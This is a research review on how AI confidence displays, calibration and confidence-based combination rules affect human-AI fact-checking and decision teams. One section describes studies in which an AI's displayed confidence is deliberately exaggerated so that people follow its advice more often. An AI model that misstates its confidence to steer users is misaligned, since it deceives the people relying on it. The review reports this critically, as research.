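Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers practised on 20 cases with feedback and then judged 40 more. Each time, they made their own prediction and then chose whether to submit it or the AI's. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, given as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. The researchers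 had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

Workers who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more often when that confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see it followed the AI about equally often at every level. This was true even for workers who had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's prediction. But the final decisions of workers who saw the confidence were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't.

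Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the AI found the same cases hard. People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, so replacing its answers with people's own didn't help even when it was unsure. When it was very confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so there was little to correct. Always following the AI would have worked as well as any rule based on its confidence alone. The experiment was also small enough that it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

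*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a later experiment with 94 people on the same task. People who saw the AI's confidence made fewer errors when its advice was wrong but more errors when it was right, and their overall accuracy didn't improve.

Whether showing confidence helps may depend on the AI. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three image classifiers. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. Someone who would be right 70% of the time without seeing the AI's confidence would then be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier and 64% with the worst.

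The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated. This may be why its confidence misled people even though they learned the correct answer after every photograph, but Tejeda Lemus and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. Their confidence display also shaded all the categories the classifier scored as likely, while the plain version showed only the top-scoring one, so the two displays differed in more than confidence.

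### Confidence that fits single answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw advice from what they took to be an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it right on ten of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right only about 26% of the time.

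The advice came with high, medium or low confidence. The researchers called a puzzle "calibrated" if right advice had high confidence or wrong advice had low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if it was the other way round. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the seven miscalibrated ones.

This result is mostly about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would call each of those mistakes miscalibrated. Right advice always had higher confidence than wrong advice in their "calibrated" puzzles (an AUROC of 1) and always had lower confidence in their "miscalibrated" ones (an AUROC of 0). An editor therefore can't use the 18-point difference to estimate how much recalibrating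 an AI would help. The difference fits better with Li and Steyvers's finding that people do better with an AI whose confidence discriminates well.

The experiment does show that people respond strongly to confidence, whether or not they should. When right advice had low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. The researchers measured this tendency with an odds ratio, where a value above 1 means that participants kept the wrong answer more often than they corrected it. The ratio was 6.29 when right advice had low confidence and 0.54 when it had high confidence. Participants also gave up right answers for wrong ones more often when the wrong advice had high confidence.

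These results came from an AI whose stated confidence was nearly useless overall, since it matched the quality of the advice on eight puzzles and contradicted it on seven. Participants, who weren't told this, rated high-confidence advice as clearly more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), but "calibrated" advice as only slightly more useful than "miscalibrated" advice (2.21 against 2.09).

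The two sets contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so differences in difficulty or practice may explain part of the gap in accuracy. The gap also depends on the mix of right and wrong advice in each set, because people who are right only a quarter of the time can gain much more from right advice than they can lose from wrong advice.

### Overconfident and underconfident advice

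*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested calibration more directly by keeping the AI's accuracy fixed and changing only its average confidence. People judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

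In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks and 30 real ones without learning whether they were right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the miscalibration, and most of the rest thought the AI's confidence was appropriate.

In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during the ten practice tasks. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI then described its calibration correctly. The table compares the two experiments. The gain is the rise in accuracy from people's first answers to their final ones.

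| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, not told | Gain, not told | Advice adopted, told | Gain, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

People did about 5 points worse when their AI was overconfident or underconfident, and telling them about the miscalibration barely helped. Those who knew that their AI was overconfident accepted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice. They trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before.

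People in *Learning to Trust* did learn to correct for an overconfident AI, but they had feedback on 50 trials, and the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones very well. Li and colleagues gave feedback on only ten tasks. They also didn't tell people how large the correction should be. The example in their warning was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A fact-checker who hears only that "the AI is overconfident" doesn't know whether to read its 80% as 75% or 60%, and may just trust all its answers less.

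The AI in the middle row was calibrated only on average. Its confidence varied by up to 15 points from task to task, and the researchers did not match its accuracy to each confidence level. The experiment therefore shows the harm from shifting average confidence up or down, not the benefit of perfect calibration.

### When exaggeration helps

The best-known evidence against calibrated confidence is *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), which found that people did better when a fairly well-calibrated AI exaggerated its confidence. Participants chose between two answers to questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcasm in online comments, and people's incomes. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's mark on the same scale, and could then move their own mark.

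People moved their marker in response to the AI's advice only about half the time, from 35% for sarcasm to 56% for cities. According to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, people changed their answers far more often when the AI's confidence was 80% to 90% than when it was 60% to 70%. The AI was usually more accurate than they were, so they gave its advice too little weight when its confidence was moderate.

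The researchers used these data to train a model of human behaviour, which predicts whether a person will respond to a piece of advice and how far they will then move. They used this model to choose two numbers, α and β, in a formula for the confidence to display:

displayed log-odds = α × AI's log-odds + β

This has the same form as Platt scaling, but Vodrahalli and colleagues chose α and β to make people's final answers as good as possible, not to make the displayed confidence match the AI's accuracy. The formula never changes the AI's verdict, but it can set a minimum on the displayed confidence, which would be 73% if α and β were both 1. The best value of β was large, so even the AI's weakest advice looked fairly confident.

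Exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve decisions when people ignore advice they should follow. Suppose a fact-checker ignores any advice the AI gives with less than 80% confidence. The fact-checker is 60% sure that a claim is true, and the AI is 70% sure that it is false. If both are calibrated and their evidence is independent, the AI is right in 61% of such disagreements. Displaying its 70% as 80% makes the fact-checker switch to the AI's answer, which raises their accuracy on these claims from 39% to 61%. But if the fact-checker is 75% sure, the same exaggeration lowers their accuracy, because the AI is then right only 44% of the time.

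In new experiments, exaggerating the AI's confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI puts the gains at about 2% to 6%. The researchers then tried the same formula on people in the UK, whose accuracy rose 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

These gains depended on the AI being more accurate than the people. The AI was right on 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, and on 78% of the sarcasm questions, compared with 73%. Exaggeration helped more when the AI was more accurate. In simulations, it added 0.7 points with an AI that was right 75% of the time and 3.1 points with one that was right 85% of the time. In the first round of data, people who saw unexaggerated advice on paintings were right 76% of the time, so even with another 8.5 points they would have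 done worse than the AI alone.

### Later tests of exaggeration

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* supports the idea that people read probabilities in a distorted way. It draws on prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people give a stated probability p the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The value γ = 0.71 comes from a survey that included Americans. At that value, a stated 90% has the weight of about 79%, 70% the weight of 60%, and 10% the weight of 17%. To offset this distortion, the researchers displayed numbers more extreme than the calibrated ones. They tested this with 150 people who decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 who decided whether to approve loans.

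Ordinary recalibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely with the extra adjustment. More extreme numbers don't fully explain this, because decisions followed them less closely in a group where the researchers picked the outcomes at random. People reported about the same trust in the AI with every version except the random one, which they trusted least.

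This experiment measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions. The uncorrected predictions were also only 6 to 9 points off on average, so recalibration could do little to change people's behaviour.

Both studies contradict the claim that an AI's stated confidence must be calibrated to be useful, but not the narrower claim that the number used in the decision must be calibrated. If people treat a stated 80% as 70%, an AI that is right 70% of the time can get them to act on the right number by stating 80%. The exaggeration corrects for how the reader interprets the number, so it has to fit that reader. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same formula for everyone.

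In the experiment with city photographs, an AI that was right 70% of the time but averaged 80% confidence got people to adopt more advice than the calibrated AI did, yet they gained less. This was probably because the AI was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the people, so they had much less to gain from following it more often. Fregosi and colleagues also object that overstated confidence makes people accept wrong advice, which matters most where mistakes do serious harm.

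Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead its users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use yet. They didn't test experts or give participants feedback on individual questions. Such feedback might have led participants to discover the exaggeration and start discounting it, as people in the city experiment did after the researchers warned them.

### Words and numbers

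Many AI systems answer in fluent prose without stating any confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares language models' own confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers after reading the models' standard explanations. People's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was much higher than the models'. This held for every model and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, people mainly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy.

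A model's internal confidence can be fairly well calibrated while its readers are badly overconfident in its answers. For example, the model may assign a probability of only 60% to a claim being false, but a fact-checker sees a paragraph of good reasons why the claim is false and never sees the probability. Recalibrating that probability can't help the fact-checker unless it is shown.

People interpret the same percentage differently, which is partly why Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels high, medium and low. Earlier researchers had treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. But a fact-checker who is 85% sure of a verdict can't tell whether "high" means that the AI is more confident or less, and an editor can't apply an 80% threshold to a label. Fregosi and colleagues suggest testing displays that combine numbers with words.

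### The fact-checker's own confidence

How people use an AI's confidence also depends on their own confidence. A fact-checker who is right only 70% of the time when they feel 95% sure will reject a conflicting answer from a calibrated AI that is 90% confident, even though the AI is more likely to be right. Better calibration of the AI can't prevent this mistake, because it comes from the fact-checker's overconfidence.

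In the first of their three studies, Ma and colleagues found that people with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) made more errors both when the AI's advice was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Part of these correlations may reflect skill, because less accurate people make more errors of both kinds and, at the same level of confidence, are more overconfident.

Their second study compared three ways to improve people's calibration, with 241 participants and no AI:

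- **Considering the opposite.** Before stating their confidence, participants explained what might make their prediction wrong.
- **Betting.** Participants could stake up to ten coins on each prediction from an account worth $1.
- **Feedback.** Participants did 20 extra tasks, learned after each one whether they had been right and suitably confident, and then saw their own reliability diagram.

Getting feedback and considering the opposite both lowered people's expected calibration error (ECE) compared with a group that had no help, but betting did not. All three methods raised accuracy, perhaps because they made people think harder. Considering the opposite was the most mentally demanding. The group without help was the worst calibrated, yet it rated its confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and consider-the-opposite groups rated theirs. Fact-checkers may therefore be poor judges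 of whether they need this training.

In the third study, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not. Both groups then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. The trained group's final decisions were more accurate than those of the untrained group and of the AI alone. When trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's, and they rejected less of its correct advice.

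Most of the improvement may have come from practice. The trained group was already right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, and the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy. They had also done 20 more tasks with the correct answers provided. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on the cases where a person and the AI initially disagreed, which are the best test of how people use confidence.

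People trained to calibrate their own confidence made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confidently wrong or right with low confidence, because following the more confident party was then the wrong choice. Such cases should be a minority if the AI's confidence reliably distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, but they could be common with a badly calibrated AI. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before giving people this training.

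### Drift towards the AI's confidence

Working with an AI can change how confident people are. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people each made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants stated their confidence in every prediction, and when they worked with the AI, they did so before seeing its confidence.

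Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's during the middle stage. Some people who had been less confident than the AI became more confident, and some who had been more confident became less so. The effect weakened but persisted after the AI was gone. It was about as strong when people only watched the AI decide as when they made the final decision with its advice. No group did all three stages without an AI, so practice may account for some of the change. But people's accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout.

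If accuracy stays the same, any change in confidence changes calibration. Moving closer to the AI's confidence probably worsened calibration for 201 of the 270 participants. During the middle stage they were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer raised confidence that was already too high. For the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI, moving closer improved calibration. An AI's confidence can therefore be perfectly calibrated to its own accuracy and still make its human partner's calibration worse.

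The table uses invented numbers to show how this could hurt a team. At first, the fact-checker and the AI are both calibrated, and all four combinations of their confidence levels are equally common. The team follows whoever is more confident and tosses a coin when they tie. The fact-checker's confidence then rises by 15 points on every claim, to 70% or 90%, with no gain in accuracy.

| Fact-checker's accuracy | AI's accuracy and confidence | Team's accuracy before the drift | Team's accuracy after it |
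|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 70% | 70% | 62.5% (tie) |
| 55% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% | 90% | 82.5% (tie) |
| Average | 80% | 81% | 77.5% |

Before the drift, the team does slightly better than the AI alone. Afterwards it does worse, even though the fact-checker's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before.

Drift also removes information about who is skilled. In the first stage, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was no longer detectable once they had worked with the AI. An editor could then learn even less about a fact-checker's skill from their confidence. And if a fact-checker's 80% partly reflects the AI's 80%, multiplying their odds counts some of the AI's evidence twice. Asking for the fact-checker's confidence before showing the AI's doesn't solve this,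 because participants' confidence drifted even though they answered first.

Li and colleagues found that people with worse calibration tended to make less accurate final decisions with the AI. The correlation between people's ECE and final accuracy was −0.22 when the AI acted as an adviser and −0.43 when a fixed rule chose the more confident answer. The link may be stronger under the rule because it always acts on the stated numbers, while a person who states 90% confidence but doubts it can still defer to the AI. As with the correlations between ECE and reliance, part of both figures may reflect differences in skill.

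Feedback after each prediction reduced the drift toward the AI's confidence. In the last stage, the confidence of people who got feedback was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Fact-checkers rarely learn which of their verdicts were right, so a more practical safeguard for them may be to judge some claims without the AI and compare their confidence with their accuracy on those claims.

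## Why two calibrated teammates can still decide badly together

Calibration is a property of each teammate separately, and two perfectly calibrated teammates can make more mistakes together than either would alone. Suppose a fact-checker and an AI each state the probability that a claim is true for each of 100 claims, and both use only the values 80% and 40%. An 80% probability amounts to a "true" verdict with 80% confidence, and a 40% probability to a "false" verdict with 60% confidence.

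| Fact-checker's probability | AI's probability | Claims | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |

The fact-checker gives 50 claims an 80% chance of being true, and 40 of them are. They give the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of them are true, so the fact-checker is perfectly calibrated. They judge the first group true and the second false, which makes them right about 40 claims in the first group and 30 in the second, an accuracy of 70%. The AI's figures are identical.

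If the team follows whoever is more confident, it gets 60 of the 80 undisputed claims right. On the other 20, the more confident teammate says "true" and is wrong every time, so the team's total is 60, ten fewer than either teammate would get alone. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result, because 80% and 40% average to 60%, so the team still answers "true". The team makes the same 20 mistakes with the log-odds rule. If it followed the less confident teammate in every disagreement, it would get 80 right.

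Forged documents could produce numbers like these. Suppose the teammates search different archives for a document that supports each claim. Genuine documents are in both archives, and forgeries are in only one. When a teammate finds a document, they know the claim has an 80% chance of being true, but they don't know whether the other teammate found the document too. If only one teammate found it, the document is a forgery and the claim is false.

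Following the less confident teammate isn't a better rule in general. Suppose the two state exactly the same probabilities on another 100 claims, but all 20 disputed claims are true, along with 30 of the 40 claims to which both give 80% and 10 of the 40 to which both give 40%. Each teammate is again perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate, but following the more confident one gets 80 claims right, and following the less confident one gets 60. An editor who knows only the stated probabilities and each teammate's separate record can't tell this kind of list from the earlier one.

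### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng and colleagues proved that this problem affects every fixed rule that really combines its members' answers. They consider yes-or-no questions, two or more calibrated teammates, and any rule that turns the stated probabilities into a single answer without using chance. Their theorem needs two definitions:

- A rule is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate teammate in every possible situation.
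- A rule is *non-collaborative* if it always adopts the verdict of one particular teammate, as long as every stated probability is strictly between 0% and 100%. If that teammate says exactly 50%, the rule must always break the tie the same way.

According to the theorem, every reliable rule is non-collaborative. To be reliable, a rule only has to do at least as well as the worst member, but majority votes, averaging and following the most confident member all fail even this standard.

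The proof builds a situation in which the rule does badly. Take the rule of following the more confident teammate. When the fact-checker says 40% and the AI says 80%, this rule answers "true" and so overrules the fact-checker. Now consider 17 claims:

| Who is certain | Claims | Truth | Fact-checker says | AI says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | false | 40% | 80% |
| Only the AI | 2 | true | 40% | 100% |
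| Only the fact-checker | 12 | true | 100% | 80% |

Both are calibrated. Two of the five claims that the fact-checker rates 40% likely to be true are true, as are twelve of the fifteen that the AI rates 80% likely. The fact-checker gets 15 of the 17 claims right and the AI gets 14. The rule is wrong on the three claims about which neither is certain, so it gets at most 14 right.

The rule also overrules the AI when their probabilities are reversed. So in another 17 claims with the roles swapped, the AI gets 15 right, the fact-checker 14 and the rule at most 14. Both teammates are still calibrated when the two sets are combined. Each gets 29 of the 34 claims right, while the rule gets at most 28.

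The same construction works for any other rule. A rule that doesn't always follow the same teammate must sometimes overrule each of them. When it does, the overruled teammate is leaning towards the answer that is right for most of the claims that teammate can't tell apart. We can then choose the claims so that the rule loses more than it gains by picking the opposite answer.

Certainty is an exception because calibrated teammates are always right when they say 100%. High confidence isn't enough, because an AI's rare mistakes may all fall on claims that the fact-checker disputes. Peng and colleagues use this exception to suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. But a stated 100% isn't always the certainty the theorem requires, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes in Sánchez's document searches showed.

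The theorem shows that a bad situation exists for every rule that doesn't use chance, but not how often such situations occur. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement gets 70 claims right on average in both lists of 100. In general, a coin toss is as accurate as the average of the two teammates, so its accuracy lies between theirs.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

Teams can do better if they know something about how their members' errors relate. The simplest case is independence, which the log-odds rule assumes. Suppose the fact-checker and the AI each had the same individual record on 100 claims, 60 of them true, but their probabilities were independent given whether a claim was true. They would then disagree on about 42 claims, and the more confident one would be right on about 27 of those. An editor who followed the more confident teammate would get about 76 claims right, compared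 with 70 for either teammate alone. In the two lists above, they disagree on only 20 claims, so an editor could tell from that number that the independence assumption was wrong, but not whether to follow the more or less confident teammate.

Peng and colleagues point out that independence also explains Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, in which a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one juror. Nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI err independently, and trying to make their errors differ may not work. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports that prompts designed to make models' errors opposite to people's had little effect.

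The other solution is to use data on how both members did on the same cases. If an editor checked ten of the disputed claims and found them all false, the editor would know which list was on the desk. Algorithms that learn which of several experts to trust need this kind of data, and so do trained routers.

The theorem also covers only questions with two possible answers, and Peng and colleagues say that it doesn't obviously extend to questions with more. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves a different impossibility result. Once the correlation between human and AI errors passes a critical value, no way of combining their answers can beat the better member. The paper also extends its analysis to questions with more than two answers and checks it against people's answers to an image test with 16 categories.

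The theorem is about the number of mistakes, and other scores can give a different result. Averaging the two probabilities is always reliable under the Brier score, because if they differ by d, the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus (d/2)². In the first list, each teammate has a Brier score of 0.200. Averaging changes the forecast only on the 20 disputed claims, where d is 0.4, so it lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.04, to 0.192. The team's probabilities improve by this measure even though its verdicts include ten more mistakes.

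Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, sets a much stricter standard than reliability. A team must beat a perfect chooser who picks the better member's answer on every case. A rule that selects one member's answer can't do this, but averaging can when the team is estimating a number. If one member estimates the Eiffel Tower's height at 320 metres and the other at 340, their average matches the true height of 330 and beats both. For true-or-false claims, the average always lies between the two members' probabilities, so one member is at least as close to the truth. Ferrario proves that under common scoring rules, no forecast between the two probabilities can beat the perfect chooser. Most research compares the team with its better member's overall score, which is easier to beat.

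### When higher AI confidence should lower trust

People normally expect that a claim is more likely to be true if the AI gives it a higher probability. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, treats this expectation as part of being rational. A rational person who accepts a claim given their own probability and the AI's would also accept it if either probability were higher. The paper proves that in infinitely many situations, nobody who decides this way can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and claims are more often true when the person is more confident in them.

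The first list of 100 claims becomes a situation of this kind if, for example, leaving out a true claim does twice as much harm as printing a false one. The editor should then print any claim with more than a one in three chance of being true. That includes the claims to which both teammates give 80%, which are all true, and those to which both give 40%, half of which are true. It excludes the claims they disagree on, which are all false. So when the fact-checker gives a claim 40%, the editor should print it if the AI also gives it 40% and leave it out if the AI gives it 80%.

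This policy does 20 units of harm, from the false claims to which both give 40%. An increasing rule, meaning one that never drops a claim because a probability went up, does at least 40. It can reach 40 by printing everything, or by printing only the claims to which both give 80%. (If both mistakes cost the same, printing only those claims is a best policy, so here an increasing rule is good enough.)

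A better AI model wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. The paper shows that it can arise even when the AI's probability is exactly right given all the AI's information, because the person may have other information.

The paper calls the property that rules out the problem human alignment. If h is the person's probability and a is the AI's, perfect alignment means that

P(true | h, a) ≤ P(true | h′, a′) whenever h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′

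Perfect alignment means that the chance that a claim is true never falls when one or both probabilities rise. The first list violates this, because when the fact-checker says 40% and the AI's probability rises from 40% to 80%, that chance falls from 50% to zero. With perfect alignment, at least one of the best rules is increasing. If, outside a small share of cases, the chance of truth can fall by at most α when the probabilities rise, the best increasing rule does at most α × (T + 1.5F) more harm per claim than the best rule of any kind, where T is the harm of leaving out a true claim and F is the harm of printing a false one.

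### Calibrating the AI at each level of the person's confidence

The paper proves that this form of multicalibration is enough to produce alignment. One method works as follows:

1. Collect past claims that both the person and the AI judged, with the correct answers.
2. Group the claims by the person's probability.
3. Within each group, sort the claims into equal-count bins by the AI's probability.
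4. Replace the AI's probability with the share of claims in that bin that were true.

For a new claim, the person has to state a probability first, because the AI's corrected number depends on it. In the first list, the correction gives:

| Fact-checker says | AI originally says | AI's corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |

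A higher corrected probability now means that a claim is more likely to be true, whatever the fact-checker says. An editor who prints every claim with a corrected probability above one in three causes 20 units of harm, the least possible. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the editor can get 80 of the 100 verdicts right by following the corrected probability. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the correction uses joint data and the editor then always follows the same member, the corrected AI.

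The corrected number is a joint forecast because it already takes the fact-checker's opinion into account. Combining it with that opinion again would make the decision worse. If the fact-checker says 80% and the AI's corrected number is 0%, the average is 40%, and the editor would print a false claim.

The first test for alignment used existing data on 15,063 predictions by 471 people, from the experiments with paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and incomes that Vodrahalli and others ran. In all four tasks, people moved further towards an answer the more confident the AI was in it. For cities, the chance that an answer was right almost always rose with both the person's and the AI's confidence. For incomes, it fell in places by up to 30 percentage points as confidence rose. The city task was also the only one in which people with the AI's advice told the two possible answers apart better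 than the AI did alone. This fits the theory, but the four tasks can differ in many ways besides alignment.

### An experiment with a card game

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within one task, a card game played by 703 people recruited online. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They stated how likely it was to be red, saw the AI's probability, and could then change their guess. They lost a point for each wrong guess, and each point they won was worth £0.12.

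The AI was calibrated by design. For each probability it gave, players faced one pile with a higher share of red cards and one with an equally lower share, so the probability was right on average. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, they showed too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's probability, and too many when it was less red. As a result, for any given AI probability, players who felt surer of red were more often looking at cards from the less red pile. The AI was well aligned with players in the other two groups, one of which saw cards with the opposite bias and the other unbiased samples.

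Another group saw cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but worked with a corrected AI. The correction sorted players' confidence into four levels and, within each level, the AI's confidence into five bins. Of the 703 participants, 302 only provided data for this correction, and the other 401 were split into four groups of about 100.

| Group | Largest fall in the chance of red as confidence rose | AI's expected calibration error (ECE) |
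|---|---|---|
| Poorly aligned | 20 points | 0.036 |
| Poorly aligned, AI corrected | 12 points | 0.033 |
| Cards with the opposite bias | 10 points | 0.090 |
| Unbiased cards | 6 points | 0.055 |

As Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez note, the AI in the poorly aligned group had a lower ECE than the AI in either well-aligned group. Worse calibration therefore can't explain why the poorly aligned group did worse.

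The researchers measured how often a player's final guess was the better bet, meaning the colour that made up most of the pile. When the first guess was the worse bet, players in the well-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the poorly aligned group. When the first guess was already the better bet, they kept it 1 or 2 percentage points less often.

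Correcting the AI had a much smaller effect. Players made the better final bet about 2 points more often in both kinds of round. The evidence was very strong when the first guess was good (odds of more than 100 to 1) but weak when it was bad (about 2.6 to 1).

The 15-point difference probably overstates the effect of alignment alone, because the groups saw different cards. In the poorly aligned group, the cards tended to mislead players in the same direction as the AI's errors, so the AI often couldn't correct the players' mistakes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that useful disagreements between player and AI were more common in the well-aligned groups. Comparing the poorly aligned group with the corrected group is a fairer test, because both saw the same kinds of piles and cards and only the displayed probabilities differed. The correction removed less than half of the largest reversal,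 so a better correction might help more.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report that alignment also made little difference to how well a perfect player could have done with an increasing rule. The groups differed more in the guesses players actually made, possibly because a well-aligned AI is easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* analyses this for a learner who finds out the correct answer after every decision. If the person has four confidence levels and the AI has ten, the learner has to work out what to do for each of the 40 pairs without alignment, but needs only four cut-offs with it, one for each level of their own confidence.

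The researchers then ran simulated learners on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. On every task except predicting incomes, a learner that assumed alignment made fewer serious mistakes than one that assumed nothing, even though alignment was imperfect. These learners were algorithms, so the result doesn't show how quickly people would learn.

### Joint records and stable confidence

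Multicalibration requires both teammates to judge the same claims, and someone to find out which claims were true. If the fact-checker uses four levels of confidence and the AI's confidence is divided into five bins at each level, the team has 20 proportions to estimate. Estimating each to within 10 points takes around 1,900 claims spread evenly across the 20 combinations, or about nine months of the fact-checker's work. It takes more if the fact-checker rarely uses one of the levels.

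Pooling data from several people would be faster. In the card game, a correction that came from one set of players helped a different set, perhaps because everyone had the same kind of evidence. But two fact-checkers who both say 80% may be relying on different sources, and so disagree with the AI about different claims.

The correction also assumes that the person's confidence keeps the same meaning. Suppose the fact-checker starts giving 80% to ten of the claims that both used to give 40%. The correction would treat them as disputed and show a probability of zero, even if half of them are true. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez couldn't check whether individual players used confidence consistently, because each player faced every type of pile only once.

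Working with an AI can change how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence drifted towards the AI's, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a case where the change was an improvement. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They made 100 judgments with feedback, practised while seeing the output of an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally judged 120 cells without feedback or the AI. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, and another saw only the AI's verdicts.

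Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their average ECE fell by 0.046. According to the researchers' fitted curves, when these people gave a cell a 90% chance of being cancerous, the real chance was about 68% before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards. Their ability to tell the two kinds of cell apart didn't clearly improve more than the other groups' did.

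Even this improvement would make an earlier correction out of date, because the correction would still treat a stated 90% as 68%. A team that relies on multicalibration therefore has to keep collecting joint data after the fact-checker starts working with the AI. If the team replaces the AI model, it has to start a new joint record, though the fact-checker's own record may still be valid.

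## Results of combining human and AI answers by confidence

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that any fixed rule for combining calibrated answers can fail, but only experiments can show how often such rules help in practice. In the experiments below, a computer either chooses between the human's and the AI's answers or merges them, so nobody has to interpret the AI's confidence correctly.

In 2022, Steyvers, Tejeda, Kerrigan and Smyth published a Bayesian model that combines the answers and confidence of people and image classifiers, and applied it to photographs distorted by noise. In their model, a human-AI pair can do better than either member alone as long as the gap in accuracy between them stays within a limit, which depends on how strongly their confidences are correlated. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* notes that the model also gives conditions under which a human-AI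 team outperforms a team of people or a team of AI models.

A simple calculation shows where such limits come from. Suppose each checker forms an impression of a claim, which averages +d if the claim is true and −d if it is false, with a random error of size 1. The checker is then right with probability Φ(d). If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weighted sum of their impressions has

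d_team = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

The table applies this to an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| Partner | Correlation of errors | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person who is right 70% of the time | 0 | 84% |
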